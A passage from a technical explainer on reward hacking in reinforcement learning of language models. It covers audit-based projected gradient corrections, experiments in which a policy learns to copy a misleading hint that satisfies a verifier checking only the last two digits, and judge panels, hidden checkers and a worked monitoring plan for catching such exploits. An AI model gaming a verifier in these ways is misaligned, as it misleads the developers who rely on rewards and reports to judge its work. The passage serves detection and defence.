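An audit adds the missing information by revealing whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of each update:

1. The policy samples responses, and the verifier accepts some of them. From the verdicts, the algorithm estimates $g$, the direction that raises acceptance fastest.
2. A trusted source labels some of the accepted responses.
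3. From the errors it finds, the algorithm estimates $h$, the direction that makes accepted errors more common. If the source audits a quarter of the accepted responses at random, each error counts four times to make up for those it missed.
4. The algorithm removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$.
5. It makes the ordinary update, then subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of what remains of $h$.

The correction is

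$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

The three-option policy shows why the fourth step helps. If the correct answer, the accepted error and the rejected answer each have a probability of one third, then, in that order, $g = \left(\tfrac19, \tfrac19, -\tfrac29\right)$ and $h = \left(-\tfrac19, \tfrac29, -\tfrac19\right)$. Subtracting $h$ directly would lower the error's score but raise the rejected answer's score as much as the correct one's. After projection, $h$ becomes $\left(-\tfrac16, \tfrac16, 0\right)$. Subtracting this moves probability from the error to the correct answer and leaves the rejected answer's score unchanged.

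If the verifier has no false negatives, it accepts every correct response, so the accepted responses are all the correct ones plus the accepted errors. The correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment, so any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. To make accepted errors rarer in absolute terms, the correction must outweigh the verifier's own pressure towards errors. In the example, this requires $\lambda$ to exceed two thirds, although any positive $\lambda$ lowers $q$. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer, because the rejected correct responses may also become rarer.

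In a bandit with a small neural network as the policy, projected correction reduced errors and raised correctness throughout training. Subtracting $h$ without projection at first reduced both errors and correctness. Errors increased under ordinary training and under a regulariser that used only the verifier's reward.

The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B on a puzzle in which each of six digits stands for a pair of digits. The full answer has 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After fine-tuning on correct, copied and rejected answers, the policy trained for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. The table gives averages over five runs on new combinations of rules and digits:

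| Training | Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
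| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run, instead of 293 for auditing all of them, and kept nearly all of the gain. Projection made learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, the policy was correct 85.0 per cent of the time with projection and 65.6 per cent without it, but the policy trained without projection finished slightly ahead.

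These conditions were favourable because the labels were perfect, the verifier had one simple flaw, and the policy could already give correct answers. When every accepted response is audited, the labels also amount to the true reward, so a good result is unsurprising. The experiment didn't test the simpler remedy of giving zero reward to each error found in an audit, so it can't show how much the more elaborate correction adds.

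Partial auditing worked partly because every accepted response could be selected for an audit. In the bandit tests, the audits covered only a fixed subset of responses. Errors outside that subset were never labeled, and the correction reduced them only if they shared enough parameters with the audited responses. In the neural bandit, errors remained common when the subset was small.

### Panels, hidden checkers and occasional true labels

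Ground truth is expensive to obtain, so developers often use a more trusted judge in its place. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which supplied any reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

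With the weak training judge, this share also rose on science questions, from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent on both medical and science questions. A developer should therefore look for a rising share, because even a healthy run has some rejected credits.

The panel probably undercounts errors, because it counts one only if all three judges notice it. An exploit that fools even one of them isn't counted. The weak training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Both gave credit for half-met requirements, for claims that the response only implied, and for statements that were on topic but missed the point. The panel members may make some of these mistakes too. They also use the same rubric as the training judge, so they can't detect harm that the rubric leaves out.

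The same study offers a cheaper signal that needs no panel. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability per token, called the self-internalisation gap, shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In each of four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because a signal can work in four runs without being guaranteed to work in the next. The gap also depends on the rubric, so it misses whatever the rubric omits.

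A single hidden gold judge is an alternative to a panel. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that the gold judge in experiments is usually much larger than the training judge, but size doesn't make its errors independent. Liu and colleagues used their gold judge to train the training judge, and the policy's outputs misled both. A checker that works differently is safer. For mathematics, this could be an answer key that the training judge never sees, and for programs, a second set of tests. But if the same person or model wrote both sets of tests, both may omit the same unusual input.

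A developer can also look for contradictions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to write software patches. A second judge examined submissions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward. The developers also searched for identical or similar patches with different grades. If two identical patches receive opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong, so developers can detect an error without knowing which verdict is correct. This check misses errors that the verifier makes consistently.

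Occasional true labels avoid shared blind spots if they come from a reliable source that checks responses at random. Suppose the source checks a fraction $\rho$ of accepted responses and sets the reward for each error it finds to zero. An exploit that the verifier always accepts then receives an average reward of $1-\rho$, while a correct answer still receives 1. Catching even half of the exploits might be enough, since Egashira and colleagues' policy stopped using a keyword that worked only half the time.

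If the developer checks fewer responses, a larger penalty can compensate. When a fraction $\rho$ of responses is checked, giving each discovered error a reward of $1 - 1/\rho$ brings the exploit's average reward down to zero. A discovered error receives −3 if a quarter of responses are checked, but −99 if one in a hundred is, and then a few unlucky samples can dominate an update. The developer would also have to drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because that division would distort these averages.

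People can supply the labels if they have enough time and information. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers under time limits, so similarly rushed audits would miss the same persuasive mistakes that a flawed judge rewards.

### A worked monitoring plan

For example, before training a policy on mathematics problems with a language-model judge, a developer might fuzz the judge with empty openers, unfinished solutions and contradictory answers. The developer would then sample the starting policy on hard problems to see which of these it already writes, and set aside 300 problems for monitoring.

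Every 50 steps, the policy answers the monitoring problems several times. The judge's verdicts give $p$. A person with the answer key then labels 100 accepted responses, chosen at random, which gives an estimate of $q$. The results might look like this:

| Step | Accepted, $p$ | Errors in 100 audits | Estimated correct, $p(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5 | 38% |
| 50 | 55% | 6 | 52% |
| 100 | 68% | 12 | 60% |
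| 150 | 80% | 30 | 56% |
| 200 | 91% | 52 | 44% |

The developer should stop at step 150. The fall in estimated correctness from 60 to 56 per cent could be due to chance, as the later figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. But the rise from 12 to 30 errors is about three times its standard error, so the problem is clear from $q$ before it is clear from correctness.

The number of audits determines how low an error rate the developer can reliably detect. If 5 per cent of accepted responses are wrong, 59 random audits have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires 299 audits. Hard problems are worth auditing more often because exploitation tends to start there, but the developer then has to weight the results so that hard problems don't count too heavily in the overall estimate.

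The developer also needs to check a sample of rejected responses, because real verifiers produce false negatives. If 10 per cent of the responses rejected at step 0 are correct, total accuracy is 44 per cent instead of 38. Without this check, the developer could mistake a change in formatting for a gain in mathematical ability.

After stopping training, the developer reads the 30 errors. If 22 of them are unfinished answers, the developer can retrain the judge on similar examples, then check that it rejects most new unfinished answers and still accepts the 70 correct responses from the audit. Training can then resume from step 50, before errors began to increase. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking one exploit delayed the next by only 10 or 20 steps, so for a while the developer should audit every 10 steps instead of every 50.
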